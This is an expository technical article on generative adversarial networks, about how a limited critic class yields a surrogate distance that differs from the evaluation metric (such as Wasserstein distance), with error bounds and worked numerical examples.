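# When a GAN's critic differs from the metric it is judged by: what is minimised, the error bound, and when the mismatch is harmless

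## What a GAN's critic measures, and how it can differ from the evaluation metric

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing artificial data that resemble a given collection, such as photographs of bedrooms or records of household saving. It trains two functions, usually neural networks, against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data points. The critic assigns a number to any data point and is trained to give real points higher numbers than artificial ones, while the generator is trained to reduce that difference. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as a minimax game. Its critic, called a discriminator, estimates the probability that a point came from the training data. If both players could be any functions, the game would have a single solution, in which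 the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

A GAN's critic can represent only a limited class of functions, and that class determines which differences between real and artificial data the generator has to remove. Researchers usually judge the finished generator by a statistical distance based on a different class, so training lowers only a surrogate for that distance. In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) point out that the surrogate's properties can differ fundamentally from those of the intended distance. For example, the surrogate can be zero when the intended distance is large.

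### The game and the distance it minimises

Let P be the data distribution. The generator is a function g that takes random noise Z, often normal, and Q is the distribution of its output g(Z). We can sample from Q easily even when we cannot write down its density. P is unknown, so we work with a sample of n data points, whose empirical distribution P_n gives each point weight 1/n.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, let the critic be a function f whose output can be any real number. They score it by the average of f over real points minus the average over generated ones. Their algorithm draws 64 data points and 64 noise vectors, adjusts the critic's weights to raise this gap, and clips every weight to the interval from −0.01 to 0.01. After five such steps it adjusts the generator once, to lower the gap. If the critic reaches the best function in its class F before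 each generator step, the procedure aims at

min over Q of max over f in F of { E_{P_n} f − E_Q f },

where E_Q f is the average of f under Q. The inner maximum is a distance between distributions. Müller, in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, gave distances of this kind the name integral probability metric (IPM):

d_F(P, Q) = sup { |E_P f − E_Q f| : f in F }.

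The absolute value makes no difference when F is symmetric (contains −f for every f in F). An IPM obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two different distributions if F is too small. If training doesn't find the best f, the critic's estimate is below d_F, so poor optimisation adds its own error to any error from the choice of F.

### Standard metrics as choices of function class

Many familiar distances are IPMs. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the IPM over the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. W1 also equals the least average distance that mass must move to turn Q into P, by a duality theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. Total variation (TV), the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, is the IPM over all functions with values between −1/2 and 1/2. *On Integral Probability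 Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) instead allows values between −1 and 1, which doubles the distance.

W1 and TV can behave very differently as training objectives. Arjovsky and colleagues take P to be uniform on a vertical line segment and Q uniform on a parallel segment at horizontal distance θ. W1 is |θ|, so moving the segments closer lowers it. TV is 1 for every nonzero θ, so its gradient there is zero and gives the generator no direction to move in.

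Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes its critics from the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a similarity measure k(x, y). The supremum over these critics has a closed form, so there is no critic to train. Its square is E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y), where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q.

Other classes restrict smoothness. The Hölder IPM of smoothness s uses functions whose derivatives up to order s are bounded by 1, so s = 1 gives bounded Lipschitz functions. A Sobolev IPM bounds the derivatives in an average sense, usually root-mean-square over the domain, instead of at every point. *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities* (Liang, 2017) defines both the root-mean-square version and a worst-case version, which serves as a Hölder class when s is a whole number. Increasing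 s makes the class smaller and the distance weaker.

Some common measures of discrepancy are not IPMs. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two densities. It is a φ-divergence, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that TV is the only non-trivial φ-divergence that is also an IPM.

### A normal distribution and a fair coin

A small example shows how much depends on F. Let P be the standard normal distribution and let Q be a fair coin with faces −1 and +1. Let the critic be any function ax + bx² with a² + b² ≤ 1. (Without some limit on the coefficients, d_F could only be zero or infinite.) The best choice of a and b gives

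d_F(P, Q) = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²),

where Δ₁ is the difference between the means of P and Q and Δ₂ the difference between their mean squares. Both distributions have mean 0 and mean square 1, so the critic reads 0. A generator that produced the coin would have reached a perfect score.

W1 between the two is about 0.535. To get an upper bound, move each normal draw Z to the coin face with the same sign. The result is a fair coin, and the average distance moved is

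E | |Z| − 1 | = 4Φ(1) − 3 + 4φ(1) − 2φ(0) ≈ 0.535,

with φ and Φ the normal density and distribution function. No cheaper plan exists. The function f(x) = | |x| − 1 | is 1-Lipschitz, its average under the coin is 0 and its average under the normal is this same 0.535, so by duality W1 cannot be lower.

The same two distributions give a different number for almost every class:

| Functions in F | Distance | Normal against coin |
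|---|---|---|
| ax + bx², a² + b² ≤ 1 | two moments | 0 |
| max(0, x − t) for any t | stop-loss metric | 0.101 |
| unit ball of the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) | MMD | 0.209 |
| step from 0 to 1 at any t | Kolmogorov distance | 0.341 |
| 1-Lipschitz and bounded by 1 | Hölder IPM, s = 1 | 0.535 |
| 1-Lipschitz | W1 | 0.535 |
| all functions between −1/2 and 1/2 | TV | 1 |

TV takes its maximum value because the normal distribution gives probability zero to the event that the outcome is exactly −1 or +1.

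The quadratic critic, which failed completely against the coin, is adequate when the generator can produce only normal distributions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its reading is then √(μ² + (μ² + σ² − 1)²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, that is, when Q equals P. Moving each Z to μ + σZ shifts it by at most √(μ² + (σ − 1)²) on average, so W1 is no larger than this. A little algebra shows that this bound is at most √3 times the critic's reading whenever the reading is at most 1. Driving the reading to zero therefore drives W1 to zero at least as fast, up to a constant factor.

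Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, prove a general version. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose log-densities are linear in a fixed list of statistics, apart from a normalising constant. For one-dimensional normal distributions, the statistics are x and x². If P and Q belong to the same exponential family, and its Fisher information stays between two positive constants, then a critic linear in those statistics gives a distance within constant factors of the square root of the KL divergence. A critic this small also keeps the sampling error low for Gaussian targets.

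*Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) analyses the game with a linear-plus-quadratic critic and a generator that shifts and stretches n-dimensional normal noise. When the generator has the right mean and covariance and the critic's coefficients are all zero, every gradient update vanishes. In the one-dimensional game above, the updates would also vanish at the coin if the generator weren't too limited to produce it.

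The generator must also be able to produce P. Suppose it has collapsed and can produce only a single point c. Against the standard normal, W1 is smallest at c = 0, the median, where it is 0.798. The quadratic critic's distance is √(c² + (c² − 1)²), which is smallest at c = ±0.707, because moving c away from zero worsens the match in the mean but improves the match in the mean square. W1 there is 0.989. A point mass is a normal distribution with σ = 0, so restricting Q to normals was not enough. When no available Q equals P, two distances that are zero in exactly the same cases can still be smallest for different generators.

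*Understanding GANs* (Feizi, Farnia and colleagues, 2017) reports a related failure, in which a Wasserstein GAN with a quadratic critic does not recover the maximum-likelihood fit to Gaussian data. The paper's own design also uses a quadratic critic but does recover that fit. It starts from the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages the squared distances that probability mass is moved, and whose dual form is not an IPM. For Gaussian data and a linear generator, the best unrestricted critic in that dual is already quadratic, so restricting the critic to quadratic functions does not exclude it.

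### Changes to F that matter and changes that do not

If F is a subset of F′, then d_F ≤ d_F′, since the supremum runs over more functions. A network critic whose slopes never exceed 1 can therefore underestimate W1 but never overestimate it. The useful inference, from a small d_F to a small evaluation distance, needs a further argument. Liang gives one in an error bound that includes a term for the worst-case distance from a function in the evaluation class to its nearest function in F.

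Multiplying every function in F by a constant K multiplies d_F by K but does not change which Q minimises it. For example, the K-Lipschitz functions give K times W1. Weight clipping therefore works without knowing which Lipschitz constant it enforces. For the same reason, the raw training losses of two GANs with different critics are not comparable, as Arjovsky and colleagues warn.

F and the evaluation class can look quite different and still define the same distance. Adding a constant to f adds the same amount to both averages, so their difference stays the same. Enlarging a symmetric class to include weighted averages of its functions also leaves the distance unchanged, because the gap for an average of functions is the average of their gaps, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Müller uses these facts to identify the largest class that generates a given IPM, which consists of the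 convex hull of F, −F and the constants, together with suitable limits. For example, single steps generate the Kolmogorov distance, and so does the class of all functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1.

A hinge max(0, x − t) is a single ReLU neuron. A network that adds up many such neurons, with output weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, lies in the convex hull of the hinges and their negatives, so it still gives a distance of 0.101 against the coin however many neurons it has. Larger weights can raise this to the full 0.535, because the function | |x| − 1 | is a straight line plus three hinges, at −1, 0 and 1, with weights 2, −2 and 2.

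Whether d_F can be zero for two different distributions depends on the linear span of F, where the weights may be of any size. Zhang and colleagues show that on a closed and bounded domain, a zero distance implies Q = P exactly when sums of functions in F can approximate every continuous function. A single neuron suffices if its activation function is not a polynomial. Quadratic critics fail the condition because sums of quadratics are quadratics. Raising the degree does not remove the problem. A critic of degree four separates the normal from the coin, but not from the distribution that puts probability 1/6 on each of ±√3 and 2/3 on 0, which matches the first five moments of the normal. Meeting the condition is still a weak guarantee, because the ratio of the bounded-Lipschitz distance to a network critic's distance can be unbounded even when both are zero only at Q = P, as Zhang and colleagues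 note.

### Moment matching, the oldest small critic

Statisticians used small critic classes long before GANs. In the generalised method of moments, an econometric technique, the researcher picks K functions φ₁, …, φ_K and looks for the model whose averages of those functions come closest to the averages in the data. If Δ is the vector of K differences and M a positive-definite weight matrix, the method minimises ΔᵀMΔ. Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, shows that this is a GAN with critic class

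F = { ω₁φ₁ + … + ω_Kφ_K : ωᵀM⁻¹ω ≤ 1 }.

The best critic in this class achieves a gap of exactly √(ΔᵀMΔ), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the two procedures have the same minimiser. The quadratic critic above is the case with φ₁ = x, φ₂ = x² and M the identity matrix. The simulated method of moments computes the model's averages from simulated draws, as a GAN does. Under mild conditions the sampling error is of order √(K/n), so keeping K small reduces it.

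Changing the loss does not remove the limits of a small critic class. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, study f-GANs, which replace the difference of averages with the variational form of a divergence such as KL. If the critic can only be a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed features, then on a compact domain the minimisers are exactly the distributions whose feature averages equal those of P, whichever divergence is used.

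*An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (2020) notes that a few informative moments would be enough to estimate an economic model, but it is often unclear which moments those are. It instead trains a discriminator to tell real economic data from simulated data, and uses the method to study why the elderly save. *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026) describes the same change for forecasting models. The simulated method of moments fixes the features to compare in advance, while a trained critic searches a broad class for those that best separate the data from the simulations.

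## The general error bound and the place of critic approximation in it

Let H be the evaluation class. A small d_F(P, Q) guarantees a small d_H(P, Q) when every function in H has a close neighbour in F. Theorists usually measure closeness in the sup-norm, the largest absolute difference between two functions over the whole domain. The critic approximation error is the distance from the hardest function in H to its nearest function in F:

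E(H,F) = sup over h in H of inf over f in F of sup_x |h(x) − f(x)|.

The domain must contain every point where P, or any distribution the generator can produce, puts mass. In *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) ensure this by clipping the generator's outputs to the unit cube that holds the data.

### From the critic's distance to the evaluation distance

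Take any h in H and any f in F, and split the gap that h detects into two parts:

E_P h − E_Q h = (E_P f − E_Q f) + (E_P[h − f] − E_Q[h − f]).

The first part is at most d_F(P, Q), because f is one of the critics. If P and Q have densities p and q, the second part is the integral of (h − f)(p − q). This is at most the sup-norm of h − f times the L1 distance between p and q, which equals 2 TV(P, Q). Now let f be the critic nearest to h, so that the sup-norm is at most E(H,F), and take the supremum over h:

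d_H(P, Q) ≤ d_F(P, Q) + 2 E(H,F) · TV(P, Q) ≤ d_F(P, Q) + 2 E(H,F).

If no critic is exactly nearest, one that is nearly so gives the same result in the limit. Huang and colleagues prove the weaker inequality directly. Replacing h by f changes the averages under P and Q by at most E(H,F) each, which explains the factor 2. The sharper form is worth keeping because its extra term shrinks as Q approaches P in total variation.

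It gives no improvement when TV(P, Q) = 1, which is common. If P has a density on a d-dimensional space and the noise has fewer than d dimensions, a ReLU generator puts all its output in a set of volume zero, so TV is 1 however well the generator is trained. Yang (2022), in *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks*, proves the related result that neural networks cannot approximate the target in φ-divergences if the noise dimension is lower than the target's intrinsic dimension.

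The order of the two classes in E(H,F) matters. It is zero whenever F contains H, even if F also contains many functions unlike anything in H. Swapping the classes gives d_F ≤ d_H + 2 E(F,H), with a different approximation error.

### A critic that is linear on ten cells

Let the domain be the interval [0,1] and let H be the 1-Lipschitz functions, so that d_H is W1. Let F contain the functions in H that are linear on each of ten equal cells of the interval. Joining the values of any h in H at the cell ends with straight lines gives a function with no slope steeper than 1, so it belongs to F. This function is furthest from h when h climbs at slope 1 to the middle of a cell and falls back at the same slope, which makes the difference at the middle 0.05. So E(H,F) is at most 0.05, and W1 can exceed the critic's distance by at most 0.10.

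Now put P at the midpoint of a cell and let Q put probability 1/2 on each end of that cell. A linear function's value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the ends, so every critic in F reads 0. All the mass has to move half a cell, so W1 is 0.05. Other choices of P and Q bring the bound closer to the truth or further from it:

| P | Q | d_F | W1 | d_F + 0.10 | d_F + 0.10 · TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
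| cell midpoint | 0.5 on each end of the cell | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cell midpoint | 0.9 on the midpoint, 0.05 on each end | 0 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| the point 0 | the point 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| midpoints of cells 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, and the point 1 | midpoints of cells 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and the point 0 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row each midpoint has probability 2/11 and the single end point has 1/11. Every f in F then has the same average under P and Q, 1/11 of the sum of its values at the eleven cell ends. The two cumulative distribution functions differ by 1/11 almost everywhere, and on the line W1 is the area between them, so W1 is 1/11. The critic's error is therefore almost as large as the bound permits. The comparison inequality also implies that E(H,F) is at least 1/22, or 0.045, so the estimate of 0.05 was nearly exact.

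The bound is twice too large in the first row because E(H,F) is determined by functions that are harder for F to approximate than the one that best separates that P from that Q. The best separating function is the distance from the midpoint, capped at 0.05. It lies within 0.025 of a constant function, which belongs to F, and twice 0.025 is exactly the W1 distance. The functions that are hard for F to approximate are zigzags that peak in one cell and dip in the next, and they are no better than the capped distance at separating two distributions that lie inside a single cell.

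The bound in the third row is loose for a different reason. Both points are cell ends, where the straight-line approximation equals h, so the critic's distance is exactly W1. The extra 0.10 comes entirely from errors inside cells, where neither distribution has mass.

### Liang's oracle inequality

So far P and Q have been fixed, but in practice Q is trained on a sample from P. An oracle inequality bounds the error of the trained Q by the best achievable error, plus terms for sampling, approximation and optimisation.

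Liang's 2017 theorem allows any estimate P̃ of the data distribution, such as P_n or a smoothed version of it. Let Q̂ minimise d_F(P̃, Q) over all the distributions the generator can produce. Then

d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ min_Q d_F(P, Q) + (1 + ‖P̃‖₁) E(H,F) + d_F(P, P̃) + d_H(P̃, P),

where ‖P̃‖₁ is the integral of the absolute value of the estimate. The proof has four steps.

1. The triangle inequality gives d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ d_H(P, P̃) + d_H(P̃, Q̂).
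2. The comparison argument replaces d_H(P̃, Q̂) by d_F(P̃, Q̂), at a cost of E(H,F) times the L1 distance between P̃ and Q̂. That distance is at most 1 + ‖P̃‖₁, since Q̂ has total mass 1.
3. Because Q̂ is the minimiser, d_F(P̃, Q̂) ≤ d_F(P̃, Q) for every available Q.
4. The triangle inequality gives d_F(P̃, Q) ≤ d_F(P̃, P) + d_F(P, Q), and choosing the best Q completes the bound.

If P̃ is a probability distribution, then ‖P̃‖₁ = 1 and the factor is 2, as before. Liang needs the general factor because the paper's smoothed estimate is a truncated Fourier series, which can be negative. For example, with a single data point X on [0,1] and only the constant and first frequency kept, the estimate is 1 + 2 cos(2π(x − X)). It integrates to 1 but has a minimum of −1. Its L1 norm is about 1.44, so the factor in front of E(H,F) is about 2.44.

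### Two routes to a smaller sampling error

Liang's inequality adds the sampling error in d_F to the sampling error in d_H. A critic class rich enough to make E(H,F) small may have a large sampling error of its own, so this sum can be costly. Huang and colleagues obtain a bound with only the smaller of the two. They let training be imperfect, so that d_F(P_n, Q̂) may exceed its infimum over the available Q by an optimisation error ε. For a symmetric F their result is

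d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ ε + 2 E(H,F) + inf_Q d_F(P_n, Q) + min{ d_F(P, P_n), d_H(P, P_n) }.

The minimum appears because we can take two steps in either order. One route changes the class first and then inserts the sample:

d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ d_F(P, Q̂) + 2 E(H,F) ≤ d_F(P, P_n) + d_F(P_n, Q̂) + 2 E(H,F).

The other inserts the sample first and then changes the class:

d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ d_H(P, P_n) + d_H(P_n, Q̂) ≤ d_H(P, P_n) + d_F(P_n, Q̂) + 2 E(H,F).

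Both are valid, so the smaller right-hand side is too. The definition of ε then replaces d_F(P_n, Q̂) by inf_Q d_F(P_n, Q) + ε.

The sharper comparison inequality is useful mainly when we change the class first, because the extra term is then 2 E(H,F) · TV(P, Q̂). If we insert the sample first, the term contains TV(P_n, Q̂) instead, which equals 1 whenever Q̂ gives each data point probability zero, as any distribution with a density does.

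When F is a subset of H, d_F(P, P_n) is never larger than d_H(P, P_n), so the minimum of the two is d_F(P, P_n). Taking the minimum helps when F contains functions much steeper than those in H, as large network classes usually do. The minimum is then at most the sampling error in d_H, however complex F is.

This ceiling is only useful if the generator term is also small. The generator term compares Q with the sample P_n and not with P, and it still uses the distance d_F. If d_F were TV, a generator with a density would be at distance 1 from every sample. Huang and colleagues avoid this by requiring every critic to have Lipschitz constant at most K, which gives

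inf_Q d_F(P_n, Q) ≤ K · inf_Q W1(P_n, Q).

A sufficiently large ReLU generator can come arbitrarily close to any n points with the right weights, so the right-hand side is zero for any finite K. The bound then reduces to ε + 2 E(H,F) plus the smaller sampling error. Huang and colleagues remark that their theorem essentially shows that the trained generator converges to P no more slowly than the empirical distribution does. This guarantee concerns only distance, so it does not distinguish a generator that has learned P from one that has memorised the sample.

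In the ten-cell example we can put numbers on the terms. Suppose that ε and the generator term are both zero. The expected W1 distance between P and P_n on [0,1] is at most 1/(2√n), so the expected error of the trained generator is at most

0.10 + 1/(2√n).

With 25 data points, the sampling and critic terms are both 0.10. With 10,000, the sampling term falls to 0.005, and nearly all of the bound comes from the critic. More data cannot bring the bound below 0.10 while F stays the same. The last row of the table shows that the actual error can have such a floor too, since a generator could settle on that Q while the critic's value is 0. For a different P and generator, the actual error could still go to zero.

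### Finite generator samples and imperfect training

These bounds assume that training can compute averages under Q exactly. In practice it estimates them from generated points. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of error bounds for neural networks, state the inequality for a GAN trained with m noise draws:

d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ ε + 2 E(H,F) + inf_Q d_F(P_n, Q) + min{ d_F(P, P_n), d_H(P, P_n) } + 2 S_m.

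Here S_m is the largest error, over all critics f and generators g, in estimating the average of f(g(Z)) from the m draws. This is the IPM between the noise distribution and its sample, with the compositions of critics and generators as the function class. The review states the lemma for exact minimisation and notes that an optimisation error adds ε to the bound.

The coefficient of S_m is 2 because the proof switches between sampled and exact averages twice. Training selects a generator whose sampled output is close to P_n, and passing from this sampled output to the generator's full distribution adds S_m to the bound. The proof also compares the selected generator with the best available one, whose sampled output can be farther from P_n than its full distribution is, by up to S_m.

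Jiao and colleagues bound the expected value of S_m by a constant times B √(D log m / m). B is the largest absolute value a critic can take, and D is the pseudo-dimension of the composed class, a measure of how many points its functions can fit in arbitrary patterns. Because D covers the generator and the critic together, S_m can be large even though drawing noise takes little compute. In their main theorem, Huang and colleagues require m to grow faster than n² to keep S_m below the other terms. Their estimator uses one fixed set of m draws, whereas the usual training algorithm draws new noise at each step, so S_m describes that training only approximately.

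The optimisation error ε depends on the critic as well as the generator. If the critic's training finds a gap within δ of the true supremum for every Q, and the generator minimises that gap, then ε is at most δ. This is because the trained Q̂ has a true distance at most δ above its measured gap, which is no larger than any competitor's measured gap and therefore no larger than any competitor's true distance. Alternating gradient steps do not guarantee such a uniform δ. Huang and colleagues do not bound ε and call estimating it a very difficult problem. They also expect it to grow as the networks get larger, so enlarging F to reduce E(H,F) may increase the total error.

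### Measuring the generator's error in the evaluation metric

All the bounds above measure the generator's error in the critic's distance, d_F, but we might prefer to know how well the generator could do in the evaluation metric itself. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020) state an inequality of this kind in *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation*. Its generator term uses a subclass of H and does not depend on the critic, and its critic term is 4 E(H,F) instead of 2 E(H,F). The additional 2 E(H,F) is meant to account for switching from d_F back to the evaluation metric after training.

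For a general critic class, this return step needs the other approximation error, E(F,H), because it replaces a critic in F by a function in H. A small E(H,F) is not enough. Suppose P puts probability 0.6 on 0 and 0.4 on 1, we know P exactly, and the generator can produce only a single point c. Let H be the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0,1], and let F be H together with the functions 10x and −10x. Then E(H,F) = 0 because F contains H. W1 equals 0.4 + 0.2c, so the best choice is c = 0, with an error of 0.4. Training instead minimises d_F, which is the larger of 0.4 + 0.2c and 10|0.4 − c|. The minimum is at c = 0.353, where W1 is 0.471, so a bound of 0.4 + 4 E(H,F) would be too low. The inequality of Huang and colleagues gives 0.471, the actual error, because its generator term uses d_F.

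A version that holds for every pair of classes has 2 E(H,F) + 2 E(F,H) as its approximation term. When F is a subset of H, E(F,H) is zero and the bound becomes

d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ inf_Q d_H(P, Q) + 2 E(H,F) + 2 d_F(P, P_n) + ε.

Critics that satisfy the Lipschitz constraint of W1 meet this condition. For these critics, 2 E(H,F) also bounds how much worse the mismatch can make the trained generator than the best available one. In the single-point example, the extra functions made the critic more sensitive to the mean than W1 is, which moved the minimum.

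### When a large E(H,F) is harmless

A small E(H,F) is sufficient for d_F to control d_H, but it is not necessary. The exact difference between the distances is

d_H(P, Q) − d_F(P, Q) = sup over h of inf over f of { (E_P h − E_Q h) − (E_P f − E_Q f) }.

This depends only on averages under the particular P and Q. The sup-norm bound can be loose because it covers every function in H and every point of the domain, and ignores any cancellation between the two averages. Some of this slack can be removed without knowing anything about P or Q.

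The bound can be loose because different function classes can define the same distance. Let F be the single step functions and H the functions with total rise and fall of at most 1. Both define the Kolmogorov distance. The function h(x) = x on [0,1] belongs to H, but no step comes closer to it than 1/2, because a continuous function cannot follow a jump of 1. The inequality therefore adds at least 1, even though F and H give the same distance. Computing the approximation error from the convex hull of F and −F, with constants added, avoids this problem and leaves the distance unchanged. Networks with a fixed number of neurons usually do not form a convex class, so this can reduce their approximation error too.

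Scale causes a similar problem. Let F be the functions on [0,1] with Lipschitz constant at most 1/10. Then W1 is simply 10 d_F. Yet E(H,F) is 0.45, with h(x) = x as the hardest function, and the inequality adds 0.90 to a distance that can never exceed 1. Write KF for the class F with every function multiplied by K. Then

d_H(P, Q) ≤ K d_F(P, Q) + 2 E(H, KF)

for every positive K. In this example K = 10 removes the approximation term completely. In general a larger K can reduce that term, but it also multiplies the critic's remaining distance, including its sampling error. Rescaling does not help the ten-cell critic, because every multiple of a function in F is still linear on the same cells.

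To reduce the bound further we need some information about P and Q. Errors at points that neither distribution visits are irrelevant, so we can replace the sup-norm by averages:

d_H(P, Q) ≤ d_F(P, Q) + sup over h of inf over f of { E_P|h − f| + E_Q|h − f| }.

For the midpoint and the two cell ends, the added term is 0.05, which is exactly W1. The difference between E(H,F) and the averaged term can be far larger on an unbounded domain. Let H be the 1-Lipschitz functions on the whole line, and let F be those that are constant below −4 and above 4. E(H,F) is infinite, since no function in F stays within a finite distance of h(x) = x. But if P is the standard normal and Q puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and +1, the averaged term is at most 0.000014, because the normal has so little mass beyond ±4. A critic that is constant in the tails therefore gives almost exactly the right W1. For targets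 with light tails, Huang and colleagues keep the sup-norm but compute it on a box whose width grows with log n, and they bound the mass outside separately.

In *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals*, Birrell (2024) uses an average error of this kind for objectives that are not differences of averages. For the objective related to the KL divergence, the generated term is log E_Q e^f instead of E_Q f. Replacing one critic with another changes this term by at most a constant times the critics' average absolute difference under Q. If both critics take values in the same interval of length 1, the constant is e. The nonlinear loss therefore changes the constant in the approximation term but does not itself require the critics to be close at every point.

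Averaged conditions are hard to check in advance because P is unknown and Q changes during training. E(H,F) depends only on the two function classes, so approximation theory can bound it for a network of given size, whatever the data. This is why it appears in general theorems even where it is loose.

Another way to relax the condition is to restrict the functions that F must approximate. If h* attains the supremum that defines d_H(P, Q), then F only needs to approximate h* well, not the other functions in H. Across a whole training run, it is enough to approximate the h* for each Q that the generator can produce. When the generator is limited, these functions may form a small family that a modest critic can represent. Liang's later paper therefore treats the generator and critic as a pair, and obtains bounds in TV and W1 even though the critic class defines neither. Smoothness can help in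 a similar way. If P and Q both have smooth densities, their difference cannot consist only of rapid oscillations that a smooth critic would miss.

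## Case 1: a network critic of fixed size, judged by Wasserstein distance

If the critic is a network of fixed size, Q can be far from P in W1 even when training has brought the critic's distance between them almost to zero. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) call the IPM of a class of neural networks the neural net distance. They prove that a generator can come within ε of any target in this distance while producing only about p log p / ε² different points, where p is the number of parameters in the critic.

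### A finite list of outputs that the critic cannot detect

Suppose the critic has p parameters, each between −1 and 1, and its output lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that moving the parameter vector by a Euclidean distance δ changes the output by at most Lδ at every data point. Let Q give probability 1/m to each of m points drawn from P. If m is large enough, at least one such draw gives d_F(P, Q) ≤ ε. The proof replaces the infinitely many critics with a finite grid.

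1. Divide the range of each parameter into ⌈4L√p/ε⌉ equal intervals and keep only the midpoints. This leaves ⌈4L√p/ε⌉^p critics. Every parameter vector is within ε/(4L) of one on the grid, so every critic is within ε/4 of a grid critic at every data point.
2. Fix one grid critic. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average over the m points differs from its average under P by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2).
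3. Add these probabilities over the whole grid. The total is below 1 if m > (2/ε²)(p ln⌈4L√p/ε⌉ + ln 2). For such an m, some draw keeps every grid critic within ε/2.
4. Replacing any other critic by its grid neighbour changes each of the two averages by at most ε/4. Its gap is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε.

With 2p/ε² more points, the probability of success is at least 1 − e^(−p), so almost any sample of that size works. The bound holds for all critics at once, so retraining the critic against this particular Q does not help, nor does giving it more real data. L can grow exponentially with the network's depth, but it appears only inside a logarithm.

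For a concrete case, let P be uniform on the unit cube in 100 dimensions. Let the critic have one hidden layer of 97 ReLU neurons and a logistic output. It has 9,895 parameters, which we round up to 10,000, and L is at most 250. With ε = 0.1 there are 4 × 250 × 100 / 0.1 = 1,000,000 grid values per parameter, and the condition becomes

m > 200 × (10,000 × ln 1,000,000 + ln 2) ≈ 27.6 million.

So 27.7 million points are enough to keep the gap at or below 0.1 for every one of these critics, where the largest possible gap is 1. The number needed may be much smaller, because a union bound over a grid is loose.

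The generator must also be able to produce the list. Storing 27.7 million points in 100 dimensions takes 2.77 billion numbers, compared with the critic's 10,000. Arora and colleagues build such a generator by combining many smaller ones that each produce roughly one point, which takes on the order of p² log p / ε² parameters. Practical generators are usually much closer in size to their critics. The theorem therefore proves that the training objective permits a solution with few outputs, but not whether training finds one.

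### The same outputs measured by W1

In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has a volume of 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, so balls of that radius around all 27.7 million points cover less than 1% of the cube, wherever we put the points. More than 99% of the mass of P therefore has to move a distance of at least 2, and W1 is at least 1.98. A generator that always produced the centre of the cube would have a W1 of 2.88, so using 27.7 million points instead reduces W1 by less than a third. Reducing W1 to 1 would take more than 10³⁷ points.

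If d_F is at most 0.1 and W1 is at least 1.98, then the approximation error E(H,F) in the general bound is at least 0.94, even if we let the critic add any constant to its output.

Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for a normal distribution P with variance 1/d in each of d coordinates. If the sample size grows only polynomially with d, W1 between P and its sample stays above 1.1 for large d. This is because draws from P have length close to 1, but two independent draws are about √2 apart.

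This example also raises a doubt about using W1 to evaluate generators. A generator that always produced the origin would have a W1 of about 1, lower than that of a generator that reproduced the entire sample, but few people would prefer the constant generator. In high dimensions, W1 can be large because no practical number of points would fill the space, so a large value does not by itself show that the generator has missed anything a user would care about.

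The usual rate for W1 is n^(−1/d). *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (2021) derives it for densities bounded above and below on a d-dimensional torus. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as much data, or about 10³⁰ times when d is 100. Real images have strong regularities, so d need not be the number of pixels. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate for a single distribution can change radically as n grows.

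### Why a weak critic generalises

We showed by the covering argument that d_F(P, P_n) is small once n is large compared with p log p. A small d_F therefore doesn't guarantee diversity, because P_n has only n distinct points. The same bound helps training, because the distance we measure on the sample is then close to the distance from P itself. Both results follow from the class having few effectively different critics.

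Arora and colleagues say that a distance generalises if its value between two samples is close to its value between the distributions that produced them. In their normal example, W1 does not generalise, and the error can go in either direction. Two samples are more than 1.1 apart even if P and Q are equal, and the measured distance is close to zero if Q has memorised the sample from P, although the true distance exceeds 1. The neural net distance generalises with a sample of order p log p / ε². This remains true when training reuses the same real data for many generators in turn, provided the logarithm of the number of generators is at most p.

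Zhang and colleagues bound the excess of d_F(P, Q̂) over the best available generator by twice d_F(P, P_n) plus the optimisation error. Only the critic class affects the sampling term, so a generator of any size generalises in this sense. For a critic that is a single ReLU neuron with weights of norm 1, on data in the unit ball, the sampling term is at most

(4√2 + 4√ln(1/δ)) / √n

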